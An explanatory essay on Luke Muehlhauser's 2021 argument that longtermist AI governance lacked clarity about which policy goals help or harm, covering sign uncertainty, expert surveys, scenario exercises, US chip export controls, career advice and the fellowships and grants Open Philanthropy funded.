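# Luke Muehlhauser's argument that AI governance lacks strategic clarity

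## What Muehlhauser argued in 2021

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society. It includes public measures, such as a national licensing law, and private ones, such as a company's internal rule about which models to release. Some people work on it because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading consideration in deciding what to do now. Their research, policy work, advocacy and training are called longtermist AI governance. In July 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who directed grants in this area for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that he and his colleagues did not know which policy goals most deserved their money, or even which would do more good than harm.

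Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Luke Muehlhauser*. Before that he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He began leading Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in about 2019, as he recalled in *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session with its staff. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

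### The 2020 post and the problem of sign

Muehlhauser first set out his argument for general readers in December 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He began with a success in nuclear security. In 1991 two foundations funded a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Ash Carter and colleagues presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the program had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case only to show how much technology governance can achieve, but it also contrasts with AI governance, because few people in 1991 probably doubted that reducing the number of unsecured warheads would be good.

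He found few aims that clear in AI. He was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition does not require human-level general intelligence. He wrote that, in a worst case, a few narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and the systems accidentally caused a large war.

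A funder cannot act on "reduce AI risk" directly. It needs an intermediate goal, such as licensing large AI developers, that is more specific but still broader than a single project. Muehlhauser could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or give the lead to states with lower safety standards. He also could not tell whether faster AI development would bring economic growth, and with it more cooperative politics, or leave too little time to test safeguards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which is different from not knowing whether anyone can reach it.

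Muehlhauser illustrates the difference with figures in a footnote. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If 20 points of probability move from "nothing" to a harm of 100 units, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Good results are still twice as likely as bad ones, but each expected unit now costs twice as much, $50,000. A funder willing to pay at most $30,000 a unit, for example, would make the first grant and turn down the second.

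Muehlhauser stopped there. The last two rows of this table extend his arithmetic and are not in the post.

| Case | Chance of +100 | Chance of −100 | Expected units | Expected spending | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant may fail | 40% | 0% | 40 | $1,000,000 | $25,000 |
| The grant may backfire | 40% | 20% | 20 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm is as likely as benefit | 40% | 40% | 0 | $1,000,000 | none low enough |
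| The funder learns the outcome first and pays only if it is good | 40% | 0% | 40 | $400,000 | $10,000 |

The last row applies to all three grants above it because each has a 40% chance of going well. Foreknowledge saves $600,000 in each case, but its effect on the expected benefit differs. It adds no benefit for the grant that can fail but not backfire. For the grant that may backfire, it doubles the expected benefit from 20 units to 40, and for the grant where harm is as likely as benefit, it raises it from zero to 40. So the less a funder knows about whether a goal would help or harm, the more it should be willing to pay to find out. These figures are upper limits, because no real study delivers certainty and every study costs money and takes time.

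They also assume that the harm is no larger than the benefit. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020), which Muehlhauser cites, argues that some well-meant interventions may do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones. If the possible harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, a 4% chance of it would cancel the expected benefit of the first grant.

Muehlhauser presented all this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He added that he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, including technical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

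Grantmaking continued despite this doubt. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that had gone at least partly to AI governance since 2015, 17 of them from 2020. They tended to pay for research on how AI might develop and which goals to pursue, for advice and training for governments and companies, and for field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and standing of the people and institutions working on a problem. They also paid for research and advocacy in support of particular goals that the staff had come to think would help. In the same post, Muehlhauser named work by others that he suspected had improved the odds, such as studies of semiconductor supply chains and a seminar series for congressional staff. He thought each item had helped only very slightly, and that some doubt usually remained about whether its effect was good or bad.

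### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser's second post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, published under his forum name, lukeprog (2021), was for readers who already knew the vocabulary. He explained why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to spend money in this field as fast as it wished, and stressed that the views were his own. He named three bottlenecks.

- **Few people.** Very few people in the world were sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the skills and experience for AI governance. He put the total at a few thousand. The estimate started from about 6,500 active members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, of whom some 40% ranked the long-term future as their top cause. For comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters.
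- **Little strategic clarity.** Strategic clarity means knowing well enough which intermediate goals would improve long-run outcomes to act on them. Muehlhauser wrote that the field lacked both this and the forecasting ability to get it.
- **Research that is hard to hand over.** It was difficult to define projects that would clarify the goals if the people doing them did not think about the question from a longtermist perspective. Now and then the obstacle was that the findings might be dangerous to spread. More often, he wrote, people with another perspective approach the same question from another angle.

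Any one of these problems would be manageable alone. A funder with few allies can usually hire other people, and most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants did go to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not longtermists. But to hire people who don't share its ultimate goal, a funder has to give them an intermediate one, and nobody could say with confidence which intermediate goals were good. Research might settle that, but few longtermists could do it, and it was hard to commission from anyone else. An economist asked whether AI progress should go faster might well study growth and wages without considering whether extra years of preparation would make a permanent catastrophe less likely.

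Of the three, clarity has the most leverage. Recruiting more longtermists adds capacity only a few people at a time. Muehlhauser himself pointed out that a clear set of goals would let a funder pay anyone competent to pursue them, whatever their views on the far future. People who aren't longtermists could also do some of the research. Muehlhauser counted a study of the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, among the work he had found most informative, and a researcher can study that subject without accepting longtermism.

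Muehlhauser therefore advised building skills, credibility and numbers ahead of an "AI crunch time", his name for a period of 1 to 20 years in which the decisions that most affect transformative AI might be made.

### What the claim covers

Muehlhauser's claim is about what people in 2021 could know about intermediate goals. It does not imply that most such goals are harmful or that good ones are rare. Several proposals then in circulation may have been excellent, but nobody could identify them with enough confidence.

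Muehlhauser did name a few goals that he and his colleagues considered clearly worth pursuing. They included particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to get high assurance, meaning strong grounds for confidence that a complex AI system is safe and secure. These goals add to knowledge or spread it, and they don't commit any government to a rule that would be hard to undo. The 2020 post still gave no full list of approved goals, because the staff's expectations were changing too much.

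A person can be very worried about AI without knowing which laws would help. In a later forum comment, Muehlhauser wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to believe that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He was more agnostic once he gave weight to other people's views.

### Is disagreement good evidence?

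Muehlhauser based his argument on hundreds of hours of conversations, over several years, with "veterans" of the field about possible goals. He found very little consensus on which goals were net positive. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions: whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk, whether anyone could robustly align broadly superhuman AI built with current methods, and how AI was most likely to lead to catastrophe. He thought agreement might even have declined, perhaps because there were now more veterans and so more views. He expected some of this disagreement in any complicated problem that depends on long-range forecasts, but it seemed worse to him in AI governance than in longtermist work on pandemics.

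In a footnote, Muehlhauser distinguished strategic clarity from strategic consensus, which is agreement among informed people on the goals. Open Philanthropy did not need consensus before it spent heavily. He thought the two were correlated, and that people disagreed about AI governance because its questions were hard to settle with evidence.

That inference is reasonable, with some qualifications. These people had talked at length, shared an aim and knew much of the same material, so if a decisive argument had existed, many of them would probably have heard it and been persuaded. Disagreement among strangers shows little by comparison, since they may not have heard each other's arguments. Muehlhauser added in the comments under his post that there had been a fair amount of unpublished work on which goals to pursue, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean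 towards its conclusions.

However, Muehlhauser was summarising private talks from memory, so outsiders can't count how many people held each view. Part of the disagreement was also about how much good a goal would do, with little dispute over whether it would do good or harm. When a commenter proposed the goal of equipping key officials to make good decisions, Muehlhauser replied that even this lacked consensus, but that some of the sceptics thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Such a goal may not be worth funding, but it isn't dangerous. His phrase "high-ROI or even net-positive" combines doubt about whether a goal is worth funding with doubt about whether it would do more good than harm (sign uncertainty).

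Matthijs Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* maps 15 positions in the field and traces their conflicting recommendations to different assumptions about technology and politics and different theories of how to have an effect. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues likewise hold in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the choice of policy objectives depends greatly on one's overall view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. Someone who is sure of one such view already has a clear strategy, even if their colleagues disagree. But if they haven't persuaded well-informed colleagues, that is some reason to think they shouldn't be so sure.

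Carrick Flynn had already reached much the same conclusion in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the field needed "disentanglement research", meaning work that turns vague and interlocking questions into ones that ordinary researchers can study. He thought few people could do it, and he had tried and failed himself. Until someone made progress, he argued, most policy work would have to wait, because laws and arms races are easier to start than to reverse.

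Flynn reported at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He noted that people had offered these arguments tentatively, while exploring the possibilities. He saw only three or perhaps four recommendations robust enough to give governments, meaning that they should do more good than harm across the main views of how AI will develop. These were to fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid an arms race and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects between governments. One of his reviewers thought even this short list might be controversial.

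Together, the two posts suggest that several years of effort had produced little clarity, and Muehlhauser said as much in 2021. But the posts are not independent evidence, because Muehlhauser had commented on Flynn's draft and both men were describing the same small group of people. Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

### What the longtermist perspective adds

In a June 2022 comment, Michael Wiebe counted eight times that Muehlhauser had used the phrase "from a longtermist perspective" and asked what it added. He guessed that longtermists were supposed to care more about extinction because they do not discount welfare just because it comes later. On that reasoning, longtermist AI governance would deal with extinction, and other AI governance would deal with matters such as racial bias in predicting reoffending. If that was the idea, Wiebe thought it misleading, since people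 who care mainly about the present also care a great deal about extinction, "because everyone dying is really bad".

Vasco Grilo replied in October 2023 that this holds only if the risk is high. If the chance of extinction is below 1% per century, or about 1 in 10,000 per year, someone who could die only from extinction would have a life expectancy of more than 10,000 years. The risk therefore barely shortens the expected lifespan of people now alive or their children. At that level of risk, only concern for later generations would make extinction a leading problem.

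The reply is correct about a single person's prospects but much weaker as a guide to policy. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which any government would consider enormous. Many people in this field also think the risk is near and far above 1%. Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* cites a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, well within the lifetimes of most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes even without longtermism.

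The longtermist perspective does matter when goals compete. Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument would justify reducing existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices, which is more than a democratic government can ask. A long delay to AI might look worthwhile on that argument, but not to someone who counts the medicines and growth that the present generation would lose. The perspective can also change how disasters rank. Muehlhauser allowed in a 2020 footnote that even a large nuclear war might have little longtermist significance, though few other people would call such a war insignificant. Some outcomes could also ruin the far future without killing everyone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists now give more attention to such risks from AI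 than they used to.

By 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist division after global catastrophic risks because, as its staff explained in the *AMA*, nobody needs a longtermist philosophy to work on dangers from AI or biology. If that is right, counting longtermists understates how many people could help, and outsiders can do more of the research than Muehlhauser supposed in 2021. But goals remain just as unclear, since two people who fear extinction for ordinary reasons can still disagree about whether a licensing law would make it less likely.

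## How to judge whether a policy goal would help or harm

Muehlhauser's advice to build capacity and seek clarity makes most sense if clarity is hard to get, but an early reader of his post thought it wasn't hard to get.

### Ordinary long-term planning

On 17 July 2021 the commenter weeatquince, who had advised governments on long-term decisions, replied to lukeprog's post. Weeatquince believed that hardly anyone had tried to identify intermediate goals and that the work was fairly easy. Published research included good forecasts but few lists of candidate goals and few exercises that worked through possible futures. People at several research groups had also told weeatquince that nobody was doing this kind of policy research.

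Weeatquince proposed the goal of equipping key officials to make good decisions. Specific policies followed from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser was not persuaded, and pointed to the unpublished attempts that had convinced few people.

That explains why weeatquince had seen so little of the work. Outsiders can't read the unpublished attempts to see whether the goals were really unclear or the arguments were just weak, so they can't conclude that the question is unanswerable. The commenter added that officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge. This affects whether a policy goal would help or harm, since a well-informed official with bad incentives could do more damage than an ignorant one.

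In October, weeatquince (2021) set out the method behind this optimism in *A practical guide to long-term planning*, which describes how governments plan decades ahead and add detail as the dates get nearer. The United Kingdom, for example, has a target of net zero emissions by 2050. An advisory committee recommends emissions limits for 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government chooses policies to meet them. For AI, weeatquince suggested agreeing on a good future 20 to 30 years away and then setting ten-year targets that lead towards it. When forecasts are poor, planners look for a robust option, one with a low chance of failure under many different assumptions, even if another option has a higher expected value.

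These methods work best when people already know which direction policy should move. British officials may argue about how fast to cut emissions, but they know that cutting them would limit warming. In AI governance, though, two people can want the same world in 2050 and still disagree about whether licensing AI developers would make it more likely.

The philosopher Toby Ord commented that longtermists mostly use their concern for the future to choose a problem, whereas planning methods improve work on a problem already chosen. That may explain why longtermists and planners misunderstood each other. But Muehlhauser had already chosen his problem and was stuck on how to work on it, which is where planning ought to help.

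The field may also not need full agreement. In 2022 Matthijs Maas distinguished clarity from consensus, as Muehlhauser had, and added a weaker condition, "strategic coherence", in which groups can pursue different goals as long as they don't catastrophically interfere with each other. He thought a mixture of views might even be better than a single plan. A group that trains officials can easily coexist with one that studies computer security, but it is much harder to reconcile a group that wants the United States to outpace China with one that wants the two countries to sign a treaty.

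### Asking experts

Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic version of the conversations Muehlhauser had relied on. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 responded. According to its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. It also asked how large they thought the risk was, when they expected transformative AI, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes.

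An analyst can use those answers to check whether people who disagree about a goal also disagree about dates or dangers. The answers about funding are harder to interpret because they mix doubts about harm with doubts about value for money, as Muehlhauser's own summary did. The 107 respondents also came from a small field whose members often read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had studied the matter separately.

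At first, people had to request access to the survey's results. In July 2023 the organisers opened the summary to anyone with the link (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), but they kept a policy on how readers may share it. Such conditions make the findings harder to quote and dispute in public.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found much more agreement, but on a different subject. It asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and 51 responded. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reported that 98% of respondents wanted companies to assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. On average, 85% supported each practice and fewer than 5% opposed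 it.

This looks like the consensus that Muehlhauser could not find two years earlier, but GovAI suspected that the statements drew more agreement because they were general. People can easily support audits before anyone has said who will carry them out or what happens if a model fails. Also, about half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

Support was weaker for practices that involved governments. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.9, while registering large training runs with a government averaged 1.1 and notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.9. Notification averaged 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

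People who approve of a practice may still oppose a law that requires it. A company can drop an audit that proves useless, but a legislature may take years to repeal a law requiring one. A law can also help rivals it doesn't cover, which was Muehlhauser's worry about tighter rules in the United States and Europe. So an expert can support all 50 practices without knowing whether a licensing law would reduce the risk.

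Larger surveys would probably not remove the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI's timing and risks. Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of this, since even with the same definition, the framing of a question can move estimates of when AGI will arrive by 10 to 15 years.

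Even with a good forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening, officials wouldn't yet know whether a particular law would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and preparing for several futures without waiting for agreement. They compare such preparation to defense planning, where officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is.

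### Testing goals against several futures

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as a group of methods for judging strategies across several plausible futures. The planner varies a few uncertain factors, such as the speed of AI progress, and asks how each strategy would do in each case. Four recent exercises apply this idea, or a similar one, to AI policy.

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared nine broad plans for getting through the transition to powerful AI. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit on AI strategy, explains that the plans differ in whether companies or governments control AI and in whether development is centralized or distributed. IAPS subjectively rated each plan's feasibility and its risks of war, takeover by misaligned AI, and concentration of power in a small group. It then considered which policy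 objectives would be desirable under each plan, and found that better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable under almost all of them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, assessed more than forty policies for Europe against five possible futures: AI progress slows, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate, or AI automates its own improvement. According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored each policy for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the futures, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept twenty policies, and flagged options as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw significant downside risks in a particular future.

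CFG mainly looked for policies that strengthen Europe's position. Its list includes faster permits for large computing sites and a single European capital market that could fund more advanced AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might count both as harmful in all five futures. CFG also warns against adopting single policies from the list, because they depend on each other and partial adoption could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities. If so, a policy that is robust as part of the package may not be robust alone.

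The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, sorts possible futures into four plans. In Plan A, an international agreement slows AI down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead over China and spends it on safety research. In Plan C, companies race with some concern for safety, and in Plan D they race with very little. In a guest post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh traced proposals through these plans and found that many had confusing effects. Most of the organisation's staff tentatively agreed with the post.

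He was confident that the US government should prioritize understanding AI development much better and preparing for an agreement with China. To prepare for the agreement, he proposed a registry of AI chips and a way to convert data centers so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. He listed five other policies as uncertain: very secure data centers, preparations to sabotage an adversary's data centers, export controls on chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and a "Manhattan Project" for AI. His confidence in the two priorities depends on his view that Plan A is by far the best outcome, although he considers it the least likely.

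**Five criteria.** The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, used a checklist in August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for ways to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They asked that each measure

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
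- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

The 23 measures that passed include protection for whistleblowers, research on how to verify agreements, and stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. The third criterion is useful because it protects against being wrong about the danger. But none of the five criteria covers how a rival government would respond, which often decides whether a measure directed at China helps or harms.

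All these methods can mislead if readers just count the futures in which a policy does well. Suppose a policy brings 10 units of benefit in four futures and 60 units of harm in a fifth. The policy succeeds in 80% of the futures, but if all five are equally likely, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 units. It is worth adopting only if the probability of the bad future is below one in seven. Scenario writers often don't aim to provide such probabilities. CFG's *The future of AI* says its five futures were chosen partly to provoke thought. Futures chosen this way are useful for finding unexpected problems, but a policy's average result across them is a poor estimate of its expected value.

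### Where the tests disagree

The four exercises reach different verdicts on two prominent goals.

| Exercise | Test | Stronger security for AI models | A larger US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Nine visions | Good in almost every vision | Less valuable in visions that preserve a balance of power |
| CFG | Five futures for Europe | A high-security European data center is one of the twenty options | Not a European goal |
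| Marsh | Four plans | Prevents theft but might hide dangerous progress | Could make a deal with China more or less likely |
| Fist and colleagues | Five criteria | Recommended | Recommended |

Everyone agrees that a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, gets most of what the developer paid for. But Marsh worries that data centers secure enough to resist a foreign state would also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing. The company might then automate its own research and advance very quickly in secret. He adds that better security might speed up the race, because a company has less reason to push ahead if it expects thieves to copy its models.

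The first of these problems has a partial remedy. Fist and colleagues recommend combining strong security with incident reports to the government and government staff inside AI companies. If those measures work, a company can keep out foreign spies without hiding its progress from everyone else. So part of the disagreement is about whether governments would adopt both the security and the oversight, since adopting security alone would be riskier than adopting both.

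Three of the exercises share a goal close to the one weeatquince proposed in 2021. Marsh wants more AI expertise in Congress and federal agencies. CFG wants European governments to hire experts at close to industry pay. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluation body. Marsh considered that more expertise could backfire by making bad regulation more likely or helping a president take control of the AI industry, but he judged this danger minor compared with that of company leaders acting in secret. Muehlhauser's point that some sceptics found the goal unimportant is also weaker now that governments have concrete decisions to make about AI.

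This convergence is stronger evidence if the groups reached it independently, but many of them share reviewers and contacts. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper on counterproductive altruism, commented on drafts of both Marsh's post and the RAND review. Agreement is weaker evidence still when groups also share funders, as often happens in a small field. Agreement between the Institute for Progress and Marsh is more informative because they start from different views of China. The Institute is keen to extend the US lead, while Marsh doubts that this would help.

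### A worked case: export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Studies of the semiconductor supply chain, which Muehlhauser found very informative, help show that the United States can restrict these sales, but they don't settle whether it should.

The case in favor is that a longer lead over China would give the United States time it could use to make AI safer, and more leverage in negotiations. According to Fist and colleagues, US companies had access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026, and American models were about eight months ahead. They estimate that tighter controls could raise the ratio to well over 100 and add several months to the lead. With other measures, such as stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of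 American ones, the lead might exceed two years.

A lead over China reduces risk only if someone uses the extra time to work on safety. In Marsh's Plan B, the government does this. In Plans C and D, which he considers most likely, American companies are also racing each other, so a company that slowed down because China was far behind could still lose to an American competitor.

Controls also have drawbacks that grow over time. Marsh points out that they encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to know where the chips are and therefore to verify an agreement. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective.

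The effect on negotiations could be good or bad. Each country will accept a deal only if it gets more from the deal than from racing, so the room for agreement is the total value of the deal minus what the two sides together expect from racing. Marsh argues that if China is reluctant, a stronger US position may persuade it to negotiate. But if both sides are already close to agreement, making the race safer for the United States may leave too little room for a deal.

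| Case | Total value of a deal | US value of racing | Chinese value of racing | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| China loses as much as the US gains | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| China loses more than the US gains | 100 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| The US gains more than China loses | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| China loses as much as the US gains, but smuggling makes a deal harder to verify | 85 | 50 | 20 | 15 |

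If controls move an advantage from China to the United States, the room for agreement stays the same and only the likely terms change. The room shrinks if controls make racing much better for the United States without making it equally worse for China, which could happen if the extra time made American AI safer. So the two main arguments for controls, time for safety and leverage for a deal, can conflict. Someone who thinks a deal is close has reason to worry that controls could prevent it, while anyone who thinks a deal is impossible will care mainly about the time.

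The details of the policy also matter. Marsh is more hopeful about controls on manufacturing equipment because they slow China's efforts to make its own chips, though he fears they may speed up the development of China's equipment industry in the long run. He also likes the idea of allowing exports of chips with built-in verification devices. Fist and colleagues want stricter equipment controls too, and a law that would require AI chips to report their location. People who disagree about export controls in general may therefore still agree on particular versions.

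In August 2026, the United States restricted chip exports to China but had approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies could legally rent even better ones through cloud services abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies had a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but that these sales, cloud rentals, smuggling and weak enforcement had cut their advantage in access to about tenfold. Congress was considering bills to tighten the controls on equipment, restrict exports of the best chips and require location checks. The existing controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chips, but the exceptions gave away much of the lead that was supposed to justify the controls.

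## What to do while the goals are unclear

In his 2021 post, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, advised longtermists on how to make decisions, such as what job to take, when they cannot tell whether policies like export controls make AI safer. He called the advice fairly tentative and hoped that some readers would think the problem through for themselves and do something quite different.

### The career advice

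Muehlhauser suggested choosing jobs and projects largely for what they teach. A campaign for a particular law is wasted or harmful if the law turns out to be a mistake, but a person who has learned to draft laws can use that skill on a better one. People can also learn what they are good at by trying several kinds of work.

Muehlhauser also recommended earning credibility over many years of service, because people whom governments and companies trust can help get good ideas adopted once the goals are clearer. In the meantime, their jobs teach them about the incentives and constraints of people in power, which helps them judge which goals would work. Because he expected a crunch time, he advised aiming for the positions that would matter most during it. People could also recruit and train others, and someone who reaches a senior post can often hire them.

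Muehlhauser was most cautious about research into the goals themselves. Several people, including him, had tried it for years without making the goals much clearer. The answers depend on many factors, few of which anyone had studied in depth. A useful answer also has to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on. He therefore advised would-be researchers to prepare by studying many subjects, talking at length with veterans, and working in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both. A newcomer could instead take on a narrow question chosen by someone with this experience.

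One subject he recommended was "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, as in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. In a footnote he sketched 17 possible layers for AI, including secure hardware for storing models, background checks on staff, and whistleblower policies. Fist and colleagues recommended stronger security and whistleblower protection five years later, so parts of a sensible agenda already existed in 2021. But Muehlhauser offered the layers only as examples, and a company could adopt most of them without a new law.

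### Has crunch time begun?

Muehlhauser guessed that if an AI crunch time comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the most important decisions to come from technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and from AI companies with very large computing resources. He thought a few semiconductor firms might matter too. He gave no argument for these guesses and warned that many of the decisive choices might come before the crunch.

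By late 2026 there was evidence for the early end of his range. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Caleb Watney wrote that researchers at AI companies saw a realistic chance that AI would start improving itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months.

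But a crunch time is a period of important decisions, and fast progress shows only that such decisions may be near. A range of 35 years is also hard to prove wrong. Muehlhauser's guess about who would decide was more specific and has held up fairly well. He named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as examples of companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. By October 2023, however, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon was preparing to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

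Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. So officials and researchers elsewhere have trouble judging how much time is left. That strengthens Muehlhauser's case for gaining experience inside AI companies.

An early crunch hurts plans that take years to produce results the most. Suppose a newcomer needs eight years to reach a senior post and an experienced professional from another field needs one. The table shows how many years of a crunch each would spend in a senior post.

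| Crunch time | Newcomer who started in 2021 | Newcomer who starts in 2026 | Professional who switches in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 to 2031 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 to 2040 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2035 to 2040 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On these assumptions, Muehlhauser's first readers gained a useful head start if the crunch starts by 2034 and ends after 2029. If it ends in 2031, a student who follows the same advice in 2026 will be too late, and would do better to look for work that is useful at a junior level.

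Some programs have adapted. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, normally takes most of a year to place technology experts in government offices and think tanks. People who applied by August 2026 will start work in summer 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon has added a senior level for people with about 12 or more years of experience. It also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people who already know government or policy into federal offices as soon as possible. At Coefficient Giving, where Muehlhauser works, one team now works on projects that would be useful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

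### What the money built

Horizon grew out of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which Muehlhauser recommended in 2021 to people who might want a career in US AI policy but knew little about how policymaking works. Horizon's founders first ran the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first Horizon cohort. By October 2023, Politico found, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. The fellows had gained access to lawmakers within about two years of Muehlhauser's post, much sooner than his talk of "many years of dedicated service" suggested.

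Horizon has since reported in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, its largest cohort yet. It also says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

Other organizations grew as well. GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowships, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to the training program now known as MATS in 2019, when it was some students' side project. The first cohort had 5 fellows. By March 2026, MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepting 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort.

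Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Some of the largest early grants in AI governance went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The first Horizon cohort cost about 3% as much as those two grants combined.

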